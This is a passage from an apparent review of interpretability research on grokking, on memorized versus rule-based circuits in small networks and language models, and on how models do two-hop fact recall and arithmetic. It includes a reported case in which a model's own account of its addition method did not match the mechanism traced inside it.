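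Later measurements support the general picture more than they support precise forecasts. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) reports that the time until generalization scales with weight decay to the power −0.64, so doubling weight decay shortens it by about a third. The amount of data has a steeper effect. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) tries to predict when grokking first appears from the point where the timescales of memorization and generalization cross. Across seven weight-decay settings and six moduli, the comparison was possible for only 19 of 42 combinations, and in those the crossing point was no better a predictor than the modulus and weight decay alone.

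Researchers can test for ungrokking with accuracy scores, without knowing the rule, but measuring the two circuits inside one network is harder. Varma and colleagues projected the output onto the waves of the addition rule and counted everything left over as memorization, because they did not know how the memorizing circuit works. They warn that this method tends to overestimate the rule and underestimate memorization.

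### Planting wrong answers

An experimenter can force a network to memorize by giving it wrong answers that no rule predicts, because the network can reproduce them only by storing them. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) did this with addition modulo 97 in *To grok or not to grok*. They trained a network with one layer of 500 hidden neurons on half of the 9,409 possible sums, after replacing the answers to 35% of that half (about 1,650 sums) with random numbers.

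Without weight decay or a similar constraint, the network reproduced almost all the wrong answers in its training data and still got nearly 100% of the unseen sums right. A perfect held-out score therefore does not rule out a lookup table inside the network. With moderate weight decay, the network reproduced only some of the wrong answers. With strong weight decay, it reproduced none and instead gave the true sum for each corrupted item, which it had never seen, so training accuracy fell to about 65% while test accuracy stayed at 100%. With too little data or too many wrong answers, networks memorized everything and did no better than chance on the test.

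To find the stored answers, Doshi and colleagues used the fact that neurons serving the addition rule have weights that follow a wave. They applied a Fourier transform to a neuron's weights for the 97 possible inputs, which gives a list of wave strengths Ũ, and computed the *inverse participation ratio*, or IPR:

IPR = (‖Ũ‖₄ / ‖Ũ‖₂)⁴ = Σ|Ũⱼ|⁴ / (Σ|Ũⱼ|²)²

The IPR is the sum of the squares of each wave's share of the neuron's total power. If a single wave has all the power, the IPR is 1. If four waves split the power equally, it is 4 × (1/4)² = 1/4, and if all 97 do, it is 1/97, or about 0.01. Each neuron's score is its average IPR over three sets of weights: those from the first number, those from the second, and those to the answers.

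In the network that did both tasks, the scores formed two clusters. Doshi and colleagues then deleted neurons one at a time:

| Order of deletion | Wrong answers in the training data | Correct answers in the training data | Unseen sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest IPR first | accuracy falls | stays high | stays high |
| Highest IPR first | stays high | accuracy falls | accuracy falls |

The middle column shows that accuracy on the correctly labeled training sums fell together with accuracy on unseen sums. The network must therefore have relied largely on the rule for both, even though it could have stored the correct training answers along with the wrong ones.

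Networks that don't reproduce the wrong answers can also differ internally. Weight decay replaced nearly all the low-IPR neurons with periodic ones, as did dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. Batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's output, left the low-IPR neurons in place but reduced their influence.

### When stored answers and the rule share neurons

Deleting neurons works only if each neuron does mainly one job. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained similar networks on data in which up to 80% of the answers were wrong. At 80%, the networks did badly on unseen sums, so a tester would have concluded that they had not learned to add. Liu and Lu then kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron's weights, and test accuracy became nearly perfect. The discarded frequencies, run as a separate network, still reproduced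 many of the wrong answers from the training data.

Deleting whole neurons helped much less, whether Liu and Lu ranked the neurons by IPR or by a general measure of strength that does not depend on waves. Individual neurons evidently contributed to both the rule and the stored answers.

A filter can add structure that the network lacks, as happened with the lookup table in *Post-Grokking Collapse*. Two checks make that unlikely here. In the filtered weights, the phases of the two input waves added up to the phase of the output wave. The addition rule requires this match, and selecting one frequency per neuron does not create it. In the second check, Liu and Lu left the weights unfiltered and replaced the function that each neuron applies to its input. Test accuracy held steady or improved, and the networks reproduced fewer wrong answers.

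The held-out test was therefore misleading in the opposite way from before, because the network scored low even though it contained a rule. But the successful method required Liu and Lu to know the rule's form, and the method that didn't require this recovered much less of the rule.

Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, found memorized items and the rule even more closely connected in small language models. They trained a four-layer transformer on 40,000 sums of four-digit numbers, 5% of them with wrong answers. The model first gave the true answers to nearly all the corrupted sums, and later memorized the wrong ones. Even then, it computed the true answers in its intermediate layers. One layer before the end, the logit lens gave the correct first digit for about half the corrupted sums and the memorized digit for about a tenth. At the last layer, it gave the memorized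 digit almost every time.

The researchers traced this change to individual neurons. One training item gave 6,108 as the answer to 3,536 + 4,028, instead of the correct 7,564. One neuron normally responds to sums from 2,000 to 4,000 and from 7,000 to 9,000. Its activation on this item fell from 2.07 before the model memorized the item to 0.18 afterwards, while its response to other sums changed little. When the researchers patched in activations from the earlier copy of the model, recall of the wrong answers dropped sharply and accuracy on unseen sums returned to 100%.

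This model mapped particular questions to stored answers through small exceptions in the neurons that compute sums, rather than through a separate table. The patching experiment didn't require a theory of how the model adds, but it did require a copy of the model saved before memorization and a list of the corrupted items. Developers rarely have such a list for a large language model.

### Loss curvature in a language model

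Nobody can say in advance what form most of the rules in a large language model take. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates weights by how many inputs depend on them. It does this using *curvature*, which is how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction.

For a single memorized text, the loss has high curvature along some directions in weight space, because a small change to the weights along them destroys the recall. These directions differ from text to text, so averaging over many texts hides them. Suppose that 1,000 texts each depend on their own direction with curvature 100, and all of them also use one shared direction with curvature 1. On average, each private direction has a curvature of 0.1 and the shared one has a curvature of 1. Over a large sample, memorization should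 therefore appear in the flat directions and shared mechanisms in the curved ones.

The full table of curvatures is far too large to compute, so Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC. For a weight matrix W, it needs only the activations a that enter the matrix and the gradients g at its output:

curvature of W ≈ G ⊗ A, where G is the average of ggᵀ and A is the average of aaᵀ

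Each pair of an eigenvector u of G and an eigenvector v of A defines a direction uvᵀ in weight space, and its curvature is the product of the two eigenvalues. In three late layers of OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data, the researchers ranked these directions by curvature, kept the top ones that together made up 60% of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero.

| Type of task | Share of original accuracy kept | Example | Before | After |
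|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% | Passages from the training data | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% | GSM8K, school word problems | 67.5% | 44.7% |
| Recalling facts | 74–86% | PopQA, questions about entities | 80.7% | 59.8% |
| Answering from a supplied text | 93–99% | TriviaQA with the source article | 76.0% | 72.0% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% | True-or-false expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% |

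The edit also worked on memorized text that nobody had targeted, cutting exact recitation of famous quotations from 99.9% to 16.1%. A rival method trained on a list of memorized passages left it at 60%. The edit made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. Curvature may not be essential, because a simpler edit that discards the weakest components of the weight matrices did about as well, leaving exact recitation at 3.0% for the training passages and 17.5% for the quotations.

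An image classifier provided a clearer test because the experimenters had planted the memorized items themselves, by giving random labels to 10% of the training images. After the curvature edit, the share of these random labels that the classifier reproduced fell from 81.6% to 3.5%, and the share of these images that it labeled correctly rose from 10.5% to 66.5%. With the simpler edit, it labeled 58.9% correctly. The curvature edit also raised accuracy on new images from 67.0% to 71.7%, so in this case the flat directions had mostly held stored exceptions.

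The loss of arithmetic is harder to interpret. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original up to 20 + 80 + 160, then answered 220 instead of 260. The original model may have recalled such sums from memory, or it may have calculated them with precise machinery that is rarely needed for other text. Merullo and colleagues say that their results do not settle this. A genuine rule for addition could have low curvature simply because most text contains no sums. Frequency had a similar effect on factual recall. Accuracy fell by 78% on relations that are rare in text, such as the chief executive of a company, but hardly changed on some common ones. Low curvature indicates that few inputs use a direction, but not whether that direction stores memorized answers.

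This method can be used without knowing any rule, and the curvature can be calculated without a list of memorized texts, although the researchers used such a list to choose which layers to edit. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses a related measure, which tracks curvature with respect to a model's inputs. The measure's peak during training indicates that an image generator is already memorizing heavily, but does not show when memorization began. The measure also cannot show how often the generator copied an individual image.

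### Expert routing during pretraining

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for a signal that developers could follow during a language model's training. They studied ten saved copies of OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter *mixture-of-experts* model. Each of its layers contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each piece of text to a few of them.

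For every text, they listed the most heavily used experts in each layer, up to 70% of the routing weight, and joined the lists into a pathway. They then measured two things:

- *Pathway distance* is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text's pathway into another's.
- *Pathway consistency* is how smoothly a single text's routing carries over from one layer to the next.

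Li and colleagues count a text as memorized once the model's loss on it is low and stays close to its final value. This is a weaker condition than storing an answer, because it covers any text the model predicts well, for whatever reason. The model sees most of its training text only once, and its loss on a text can be low before it has seen that text, as they acknowledge.

After the loss on a group of texts leveled off, accuracy on related benchmark questions often kept rising. Over the same period, texts from the same field began to share more of their pathways. Pairs of one math text and one code text showed no such trend, which is evidence against the increased sharing being a general side effect of longer training.

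Across mathematics, code, common sense and chemistry, benchmark accuracy correlated with pathway distance at −0.93 to −0.98 and with consistency at 0.92 to 0.99. Loss on separate validation texts predicted accuracy poorly, with correlations from −0.58 to 0.55.

These figures are weaker evidence than they look because they come from at most ten copies of one model, and any two quantities that change steadily over so few points will correlate strongly. Li and colleagues also included only copies saved after benchmark accuracy had begun its sustained rise, so the correlations do not show that routing could have signaled the start of that rise. A single low pathway distance is also ambiguous, because the distance was low at the beginning of training, when nearly all texts took the same route.

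Researchers can compute the two measures without a test set or any idea of what rule the model might be learning. For the same reason, the measures cannot identify the rule. When texts share a pathway, the model may be applying either a general algorithm or a shortcut to them.

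## Two-step questions about facts, and a rule that works only for some of them

A network has to store a fact such as the name of Barack Obama's wife, because no rule yields it. Any network that answers questions about facts therefore needs some kind of lookup table, however well it generalizes, and the only general rule it can learn is how to combine the facts it has stored. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to combine two facts at a time. The networks learned a rule that worked for most of their facts but never for the rest.

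### The task and the training curves

"Barack's wife was born in?" is a two-step question. Answering it takes two facts, that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964. Michelle is the *bridge entity*, the answer to the first step and the subject of the second. The network has to give the year without first writing "Michelle".

Wang and colleagues invented the facts so that the network could learn them only from the training data. They created 2,000 entities and 200 relations, and gave each entity 20 relations to random other entities, for a total of 40,000 single facts. The network saw all the facts during training. In the main run, it also saw 273,600 two-step questions, which the team built from only 95% of the facts. The remaining 2,000 facts appeared in training only as single facts.

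The in-distribution test uses new combinations of the 38,000 facts that appeared in two-step questions during training. The out-of-distribution (OOD) test combines pairs of the 2,000 held-out facts, which the network had learned individually but which had never appeared in a two-step training question.

After about 14,000 training steps, the eight-layer network answered more than 99% of its training questions correctly. Up to that point, its accuracy on unseen in-distribution questions had never exceeded 9.2%. That accuracy approached 100% after about 50 times as much training, so this is another case of grokking. The network showed no sign of success on the OOD test even after 2 million steps. Larger networks learned in fewer steps but showed the same pattern. A developer who held out a random sample of two-step questions, as is usual, would have seen a nearly perfect score and missed the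 failure.

The number of two-step questions per single fact determined how soon the network generalized. With 18 questions per fact instead of 7.2, it reached 96.7% on unseen questions before it had finished fitting the training set. Adding more entities at a fixed ratio had no such effect, which complicates Varma and colleagues' idea of a critical data size. The difference in how much each solution must store explains this. In the main run, a table of every single fact and every training question would have 313,600 entries, while a network that combines facts needs at most two copies of each fact, or 80,000 entries. Doubling the number of entities doubles both counts, so it favors neither solution. Adding more questions per fact lengthens the table but adds little to what a network that combines facts must store. Wang and colleagues therefore argue that the distribution of the data matters,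 not its size.

### Two lookups in a row

To find the circuit, they applied activation patching and the logit lens to 300 training questions. For each patch, they changed one word of the question to give it a different answer, for instance by replacing "Barack's wife" with "Barack's mother". They then inserted an activation from the altered question while the network processed the original question, and recorded how often this changed the network's answer.

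In this circuit, the layers up to layer 5 look up the first fact, so the activation above the word "wife" comes to represent Michelle. The position of "born in" retains that relation. The later layers combine Michelle with the relation and look up 1964.

Each half of this circuit is a lookup table. The lower table takes an entity and a relation as they appear in the question, and the upper table takes the bridge entity as an internal activation. The general part is the procedure that passes the result of the first lookup to the second.

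Anyone relying on the logit lens alone would have dated this circuit much too early, because the lens already showed the bridge entity at layer 5 when the network had only memorized its training questions. Patching showed that this activation had very little effect on the answer at that stage, and that its effect grew greatly during grokking. Before grokking, the network most likely went directly from the whole question to a stored answer. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) found the same thing in a similar network in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* During the memorization phase, they could read the right bridge entity from layer 5 in 92.1% of cases where the first fact was a practiced one, although the network could not yet answer new two-step questions.

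### Why the held-out facts fail

Training adds a fact to the upper table only if doing so helps with the training questions. The lower layers can answer a single-fact question on their own, so a second copy doesn't help if the fact appears only by itself. On OOD questions, Wang and colleagues found the correct bridge entity and relation at layer 5, just as on familiar questions. The first lookup had therefore worked, but the second failed because the upper layers had no entry for the second fact.

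If this account is right, a held-out fact should still be usable in the first step, where only the lower table matters. The OOD test of Wang and colleagues could not show this because it used held-out facts in both steps. Ye and colleagues tested all four combinations:

| First fact | Second fact | Result on unseen questions |
|---|---|---|
| Practiced | Practiced | Learned after a delay |
| Held out | Practiced | Learned later still |
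| Practiced | Held out | Never learned |
| Held out | Held out | Never learned |

They also created gaps in the upper table by removing every training question that used certain practiced facts in the second step, while keeping the questions that used those facts in the first. The network then failed on test questions that needed those facts in the second step and did as well as before on all others. In the unaltered data, the more often a fact had appeared in the second step during training, the earlier the network could use it there.

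Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, tested the account by preventing the last position in the question from reading information at the position before it in the upper layers (6 to 8). Accuracy dropped to almost zero on two-step questions but hardly changed on single-fact questions, because there the answer was already in place and the upper layers only had to pass it on.

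The researchers then tried to repair the network by training only the layers above layer 5 on the held-out facts, with each fact fed in as a pair of internal activations instead of words. They alternated this with ordinary training and added no two-step questions about those facts. Accuracy rose substantially on both kinds of question that had failed. This is the best evidence for the account, because it is hard to see why adding the missing entries would help if something else had been wrong.

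The network had learned a heuristic that was unusually hard to detect. A network that uses plain addition in place of addition modulo 113 fails on large totals, which a tester can recognize. Here, nothing about a question shows whether the network will fail on it, because that depends on how the training data used the question's second fact. A tester who suspects the problem can still find it without looking inside the network by asking, for each fact, at least one two-step question that uses it second, and a tester who knows the circuit can see that these are the questions to ask.

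The failure occurs only when the model answers in one pass. If it writes "Michelle" before it answers, the name becomes part of its input, and the lower layers can look up her year of birth like any other single fact.

### Why comparison questions escape

Wang and colleagues also trained networks to compare two entities, for example to say whether one person is younger than, older than or the same age as another. The data covered 1,000 entities with 20 attributes each, and every attribute had 20 possible values. The team again held some facts out of the comparison questions, this time 10%. The network again generalized only after a long delay, but then it also answered questions about the held-out facts.

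Both tasks require two facts, so a tester would have had little reason to expect different results. The circuits differ because neither age depends on the other. The lower layers look up both ages at once, and the upper layers compare them. Each fact is therefore needed only in the lower table, where training on single facts puts it. The upper layers need to store only the order of the 20 values, which is the same for every entity.

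In a harder version, the training data included some comparisons between held-out entities and familiar ones, but not the held-out entities' attribute values. The network then had to compare held-out entities with each other, and it answered 99.3% of these questions correctly. When Wang and colleagues queried it directly for the missing values, it produced most of them correctly. A table of the training comparisons could not have supplied those values.

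### Using the same layers twice

If composition fails because the upper layers lack a copy of some facts, letting both steps use the same table should help. Wang and colleagues gave the last four layers of their network the same weights as the first four. Accuracy on the out-of-distribution test then rose, though much more slowly than on the in-distribution test.

In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) passed each question through the same four layers several times. With one pass, the network never learned to answer OOD questions. It learned them in about 7,000 epochs with two passes and about 2,000 with four. For comparison, they trained an ordinary eight-layer transformer, which does as much computation as two passes. It found the bridge entity on OOD questions but failed at the second lookup, as the account predicts. Zhang and colleagues also used two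 passes. One of their networks reached 97% when only the second fact was held out and 84% when both were. On real facts from Wikidata, phrased in ordinary language, the figures were 79% and 66%.

Sharing layers does not always work this well. Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) set a stricter test in *DiscoLoop*, with a separate group of 500 entities that never appeared in any two-step training question. Their layer-sharing network got 71.1% of unseen in-distribution questions right but only 8.3% of OOD questions. A missing copy could not explain the OOD failures, since the shared layers answered every single-fact question correctly in one pass. The bridge entity was also present after the first pass, when the logit lens gave it a probability of almost exactly 1 on both tests.

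The problem was the form in which the first pass handed the bridge entity over. A network represents each input word by a vector called an *embedding*, and the shared layers had learned to look up facts from embeddings. Fu and colleagues measured how closely the activation for the bridge entity pointed in the same direction as that entity's embedding, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. The average was 0.33 on in-distribution questions and 0.27 on OOD questions. They then moved the activation toward the embedding of the entity that the logit lens ranked first:

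new activation = (1 − α) × old activation + α × rescaled embedding

Without any change to the weights, OOD accuracy rose from 8.3% to 25.9% with α = 0.1 and came close to 100% with α near 0.5. An analyst who relied on the logit lens would have found a perfect bridge entity in a network that got over 90% of OOD questions wrong.

### Clustered representations are necessary but not sufficient

Ye and colleagues looked for a better signal than readability. Michelle can be the bridge entity in a question about Barack's wife or one about Malia's mother. For the upper layers to process both questions the same way, the activations for Michelle should be similar in each. Ye and colleagues therefore measured how tightly the activations for each bridge entity clustered around their average.

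The activations for practiced facts became more clustered as accuracy on in-distribution questions rose. The activations for held-out facts joined the existing clusters later, at about the time the network learned to answer questions that began with a held-out fact.

To test whether this link was causal, they also took the activation for Michelle from one question, inserted it into a question about someone else, and checked whether the network now answered the second step for Michelle. This almost never worked during the memorization phase, but it worked in the middle layers once the network had generalized. Zhang and colleagues similarly replaced an activation with one for the same entity taken from a different fact. The share of answers that stayed correct rose along with test accuracy, first for practiced facts and later for held-out ones.

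Ye and colleagues conclude that clustering is necessary for generalization but not sufficient. The claim that it is not sufficient is well supported. In a larger model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and in three-step questions, the clusters formed early and accuracy caught up only later. The network also fails on questions with a practiced fact first and a held-out fact second, even though the bridge entity is well clustered, because it also needs to have learned the second lookup.

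The evidence that clustering is necessary is more indirect. When half or more of the single facts were held out, the activations for those held-out facts never joined the clusters, and the network could not use those facts in the first step of a question. But changing the share of held-out facts alters more than the clusters, and nobody broke up only the clusters in a working network.

Ye and colleagues also trained a network on two-step questions but left out the single facts behind them. At first the network could still answer questions about many of those facts, which suggests that it held the bridge entity in a readable form. It later lost this ability, but its accuracy on new two-step questions kept rising. The researchers infer that it had switched to a form that the second step could use but that could not be decoded. A network may therefore combine facts properly even if the logit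 lens finds no bridge entity.

### A grokking curve without the bridge entity

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, asked whether a late jump in test accuracy means a network has formed the two-lookup circuit. They used a layer-sharing transformer and the same design of 40,000 facts, with 18 two-step questions per practiced fact. In the standard run, the network fitted its training data after about 100,000 steps. Over the next 200,000 steps, the logit lens began to show the right bridge entity on OOD questions. The network answered those questions reliably only after about a million steps.

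In two further runs, they added training questions that paired a held-out fact with a practiced one, but none that paired two held-out facts, so the OOD test questions were still new.

- When the held-out facts appeared in both positions, the network learned the OOD questions within 300,000 steps, and the bridge entity was present for every correct answer. The circuit therefore does not depend on a long delay.
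- When the held-out facts appeared only in the second position, the accuracy curve still looked like grokking, but the network reached its correct answers without the right bridge entity in its middle layers. He and colleagues call this *fake grokking*.

They do not establish how the second network got its answers. It may have used a direct link between the subject and the answer. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (Lin, Chen and Xu, 2025) found such a link in a related experiment, which trained networks only on single facts and on the trivial task of repeating each bridge entity. The networks could then answer two-step questions, although they had seen none in training.

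Their simplified one-layer network shows how. Each word in the question adds its own score to every candidate answer:

score(1964) = score from "Barack" + score from "wife" + score from "born in"

Training a network on Barack → Michelle and Michelle → 1964 tends to produce shared weights, so "Barack" by itself raises the score for 1964. The relations only indicate the type of answer. This shortcut works as long as each subject has one possible answer. But suppose the network must also give 1942 as the year Barack's mother was born. "Barack" then raises the scores for both years, and if "wife" adds to the score for 1964, it does so for every other subject too. Accuracy fell in the simplified network, a standard GPT-2 and three more modern designs as the number of possible first relations rose from one to nine.

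A behavioral test for this shortcut is to leave the first relation out of the prompt. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained language models on single facts and gave them prompts such as "the novel was born in the city of", which don't mention the author. When a model had newly learned to answer a two-step question, its probability for the right city had usually risen on the shortened prompt too. The same test could show whether a fake-grokked network uses a direct link.

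The diagnosis of fake grokking also depends on the logit lens, which can miss a bridge entity that the network represents in another form. Such a miss is less likely here than in the experiment by Ye and colleagues, because He and colleagues kept all the single facts in the training data. Patching the middle layers would be a more direct check, but He and colleagues instead tested whether the networks could use new facts.

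### Adding new facts

A person who understands how to combine two facts can do it with a fact they have just learned. He et al. fine-tuned their networks on 2,000 new facts about the old entities. To keep the networks from forgetting, they included 8,000 of the old facts and the two-step questions that could be built from them. They then asked two-step questions involving the new facts.

The fake-grokked network memorized the new facts but could not combine them with old ones. The network with the genuine circuit did better, but only when the new fact came first. It could then often find the bridge entity and complete the second step immediately. When the new fact came second, it found the right bridge entity but gave the wrong answer. To use new facts in the second position, it needed another long period of training or many more two-step examples containing them. The network that had learned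 the circuit quickly, from questions with held-out facts in both positions, behaved the same way.

So two networks with comparable scores on the OOD test differed internally, and the one without the bridge entity later failed where the other partly succeeded. Differences in training data do not obviously explain this. Neither the fake-grokked network nor the network from the standard run had practiced the held-out facts in the first position, yet the standard run's network could use new facts there.

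He and colleagues found fake grokking with only one way of adding questions, and each run took so many steps that they could not search widely for others. They studied only layer-sharing transformers. An ordinary transformer trained on the standard data never passes the OOD test, so it has no high score to double-check.

The genuine circuit's failure is harder to explain. Missing copies should not be the cause, because the layers that learn a new fact also perform the second lookup. The misalignment that Fu and colleagues corrected is a plausible cause, but they did not study facts that a network learns later. An analyst who took a correct bridge entity as proof of a general algorithm would have expected new facts to work in both positions. The logit lens distinguished the two networks before any fine-tuning, but it did not show that the better one would fail when a new fact came second.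 Ordinary two-step questions about the new facts revealed both failures.

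## Partial rules and small tables in language-model arithmetic

A large language model has to store facts, but it can work out 226 − 68 with a short procedure instead of storing the answer. Arithmetic is therefore a clearer test than factual questions of whether a model has learned a general algorithm. Researchers who looked inside models doing short sums have variously described the mechanism as a collection of heuristics, two parallel paths that share a small table, and a form of rotation.

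### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four language models: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They gave the models prompts such as "226 − 68 =", with each number small enough to be processed as a single *token*, or unit of text. For Llama3-8B, the main subject, this meant numbers up to 1,000.

They used activation patching to find the circuit, taking the replacement activations from other problems, such as "21 + 17 =". They measured how far each patch moved the model from the right answer r toward the other problem's answer r′:

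effect = ½ × [(P*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P*(r)) / P*(r)]

P is a probability before the patch, and P* is the same probability after it. Only a few attention heads had much effect, and each copied a number or the operator to the last position, which holds the equals sign. From layer 16 of 32 onward, a probe could read the answer at that position. The components acting there were layers of neurons, so these must assemble the answer.

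The circuit kept 96% of the full model's performance when the researchers replaced everything outside it with average activations. They measured performance using the right answer's score as a fraction of the highest score. This is more lenient than accuracy, because a right answer that scores just below the highest still counts as nearly perfect.

About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to keep most of this performance. Nikankin and colleagues plotted each neuron's activation against the two numbers in the problem. Most responded to a whole class of problems, whereas a neuron that stored one answer would respond at a single point. One neuron in layer 24, for example, is active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range.

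This neuron is active for 226 − 68, where the answer is 158. Suppose a second neuron favors answers ending in 8. The two rules together leave 158, 168 and 178. If a third neuron favors answers from 140 to 165, that leaves only 158. No single neuron identifies 158, but their contributions add up, and only 158 receives all three.

The researchers drew up a list of such heuristics by eye, including ranges, remainders and digit patterns. They counted a neuron as a match if the problems that activated it most overlapped sufficiently with those the heuristic covers. For each of the four operations, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons matched at least one heuristic. A match shows only that a human description fits the neuron, so they also ran two ablation tests:

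- They disabled all neurons of one heuristic type. Accuracy on problems that fit the heuristic fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and on average it fell less on problems that did not fit.
- They took one problem at a time and disabled neurons from several heuristics that fit it. This reduced accuracy much more than disabling as many neurons from heuristics that did not fit.

The first test left most answers intact, partly because the model uses several heuristics for each answer. The second test is stronger evidence because the researchers chose the neurons using only the numbers in the problem and its answer.

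The heuristics developed gradually. Nikankin and colleagues examined saved copies of Pythia-6.9B from training step 23,000, the first that did arithmetic well, to step 143,000. On average, the neurons that a copy shared with the final model accounted for 79% of what its heuristics contributed. Disabling 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero in every copy. They found no sign of a switch from one mechanism to another, unlike in the modular addition networks that grokked. The model may have used a different mechanism before step 23,000, when it was not yet good at arithmetic.

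They also compared 50 problems that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. The problems it got wrong had more matching neurons, but those neurons gave slightly less total support to the right answer. This explains errors only after the fact, because a researcher has to run the model on the problem and already know the right answer to calculate its total support.

### Two paths to 95

A neuron that is active when the answer ends in 8 must depend on earlier steps for that information. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, traced such steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, where they worked. They trained a second network to reproduce the output of the model's neuron layers using *features*, units that are mostly inactive and often have a recognizable meaning. For a given prompt, they drew an *attribution graph*, which shows how much each active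 feature contributed to later features and to the answer. The second network may not work the way the model does, so they checked the graphs by changing activations in the model itself.

For 36 + 59, the graph contains two main kinds of path. One estimates the size of the answer, with features for "about 36" and "about 60" leading to a feature for sums near 92. The other handles the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a lookup-table feature for that pair, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. A path of medium precision also helps narrow the answer down.

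The process uses the size estimate instead of carrying a one from the units to the tens. This works if the estimate is off by less than 5, but an estimate of 89 would give 85 instead of 95.

To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the activations of chosen features. Reversing the feature for "ends in 6" changed the answer from 95 to 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit matched that of 9 + 9. Reversing "ends in 9" gave 91, not the 92 expected from 6 + 6. The two paths are therefore largely separate, but the graph does not predict every effect of an intervention.

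When asked how it got 95, the model answered that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The attribution graph for that conversation showed the same features as before and no carrying, so asking the model for its method, which is a behavioral test, gave the wrong mechanism in this case. The model presumably learned to explain addition from explanations that people wrote, separately from learning to add.

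### How a ten-by-ten table can be general

A table of last digits works for numbers of any length, like the digit sums a child memorizes for adding on paper. It needs only 100 entries because the last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the numbers being added. A table of complete answers needs 10,000 entries just to cover the numbers from 0 to 99, and it still doesn't include 100 + 7. The small table can be part of a general method because another step first reduces any pair of numbers to their last digits, which match one of its entries.

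The architecture helps explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku has such a table. A feature adds up the contributions from each number and becomes active if the total exceeds a threshold. To detect every sum of 5, a single feature would need totals above the threshold for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 are made up of the same four contributions, so at least one of them would also exceed the threshold, and the feature would be active for a sum of 4 or 6. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that the model needs an intermediate step, which features for particular pairs of digits provide.

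Researchers at Anthropic also found the feature for 6 and 9 active in text that contains no written sum. One example was a table of astronomical observations, where an observation began at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted about 39 minutes, so the next number was likely to be 45. Another was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, gives 1995 as the year of volume 36. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the table is more than a record of familiar sums, because the model uses it in different kinds of text where predicting the next number requires addition.

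The half of the method that estimates the sum may not extend as far as the other half. The estimate has to be within 5 of the true sum, which is easy for two-digit numbers but would require an accuracy of about one part in a billion for ten-digit numbers. A model would then have to work through the digits in several steps. The experiments on two-digit sums do not show whether Claude 3.5 Haiku can do this.

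### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, began with the way a model represents numbers. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, which the models got right 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the time. They found that nine quantities describe much of what the models use about a number a when adding. One is a itself, and the rest are its positions on four circles:

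a, and cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

T is the number of steps in one full turn. A point that moves around a circle while moving along a line traces a helix, so the researchers call this a generalized helix.

On the circle with T = 10, 36 is 0.6 of a turn from the start and 59 is 0.9 of a turn. They add up to 1.5 turns, which ends at the half-turn position shared by numbers ending in 5. On the circle with T = 100, 0.36 and 0.59 of a turn add up to 0.95, the position of 95. This second circle would be enough to give the last two digits if the model could read it exactly, but neighboring numbers on it are only 3.6 degrees apart, compared with 36 degrees on the first. The straight-line part distinguishes 95 from 195. This angle addition is the Clock algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found in their modular addition network.

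To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it a problem with a different first number, then patched in information about the original number. Patching in the full activation raised the original answer's score by 8.34 at the most effective layer. The nine-number helix raised it by 7.21, a standard nine-number statistical summary by 6.13, and a polynomial by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone does not explain the result. Removing the helix from the activation did about as much damage as removing the whole activation.

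The researchers then followed the computation through GPT-J's 28 layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the helices for the two numbers to the last position. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and neurons in layers 19 to 27 turn it into scores for possible answers. The researchers could not isolate how the neurons combine the two helices into one, so they did not establish that the model adds angles. The evidence that GPT-J represents numbers as helices is therefore stronger than the evidence that it uses the Clock procedure to add them.

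Small errors would ruin addition based on numbers' positions along a straight line, though the method would seem simpler. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's representation of numbers that captured 99.7% of the variation along it. When they used positions on this line to add, fewer than 20% of the sums with answers below 100 came out right, while GPT-J itself got more than 80% of them right.

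### How far the accounts conflict

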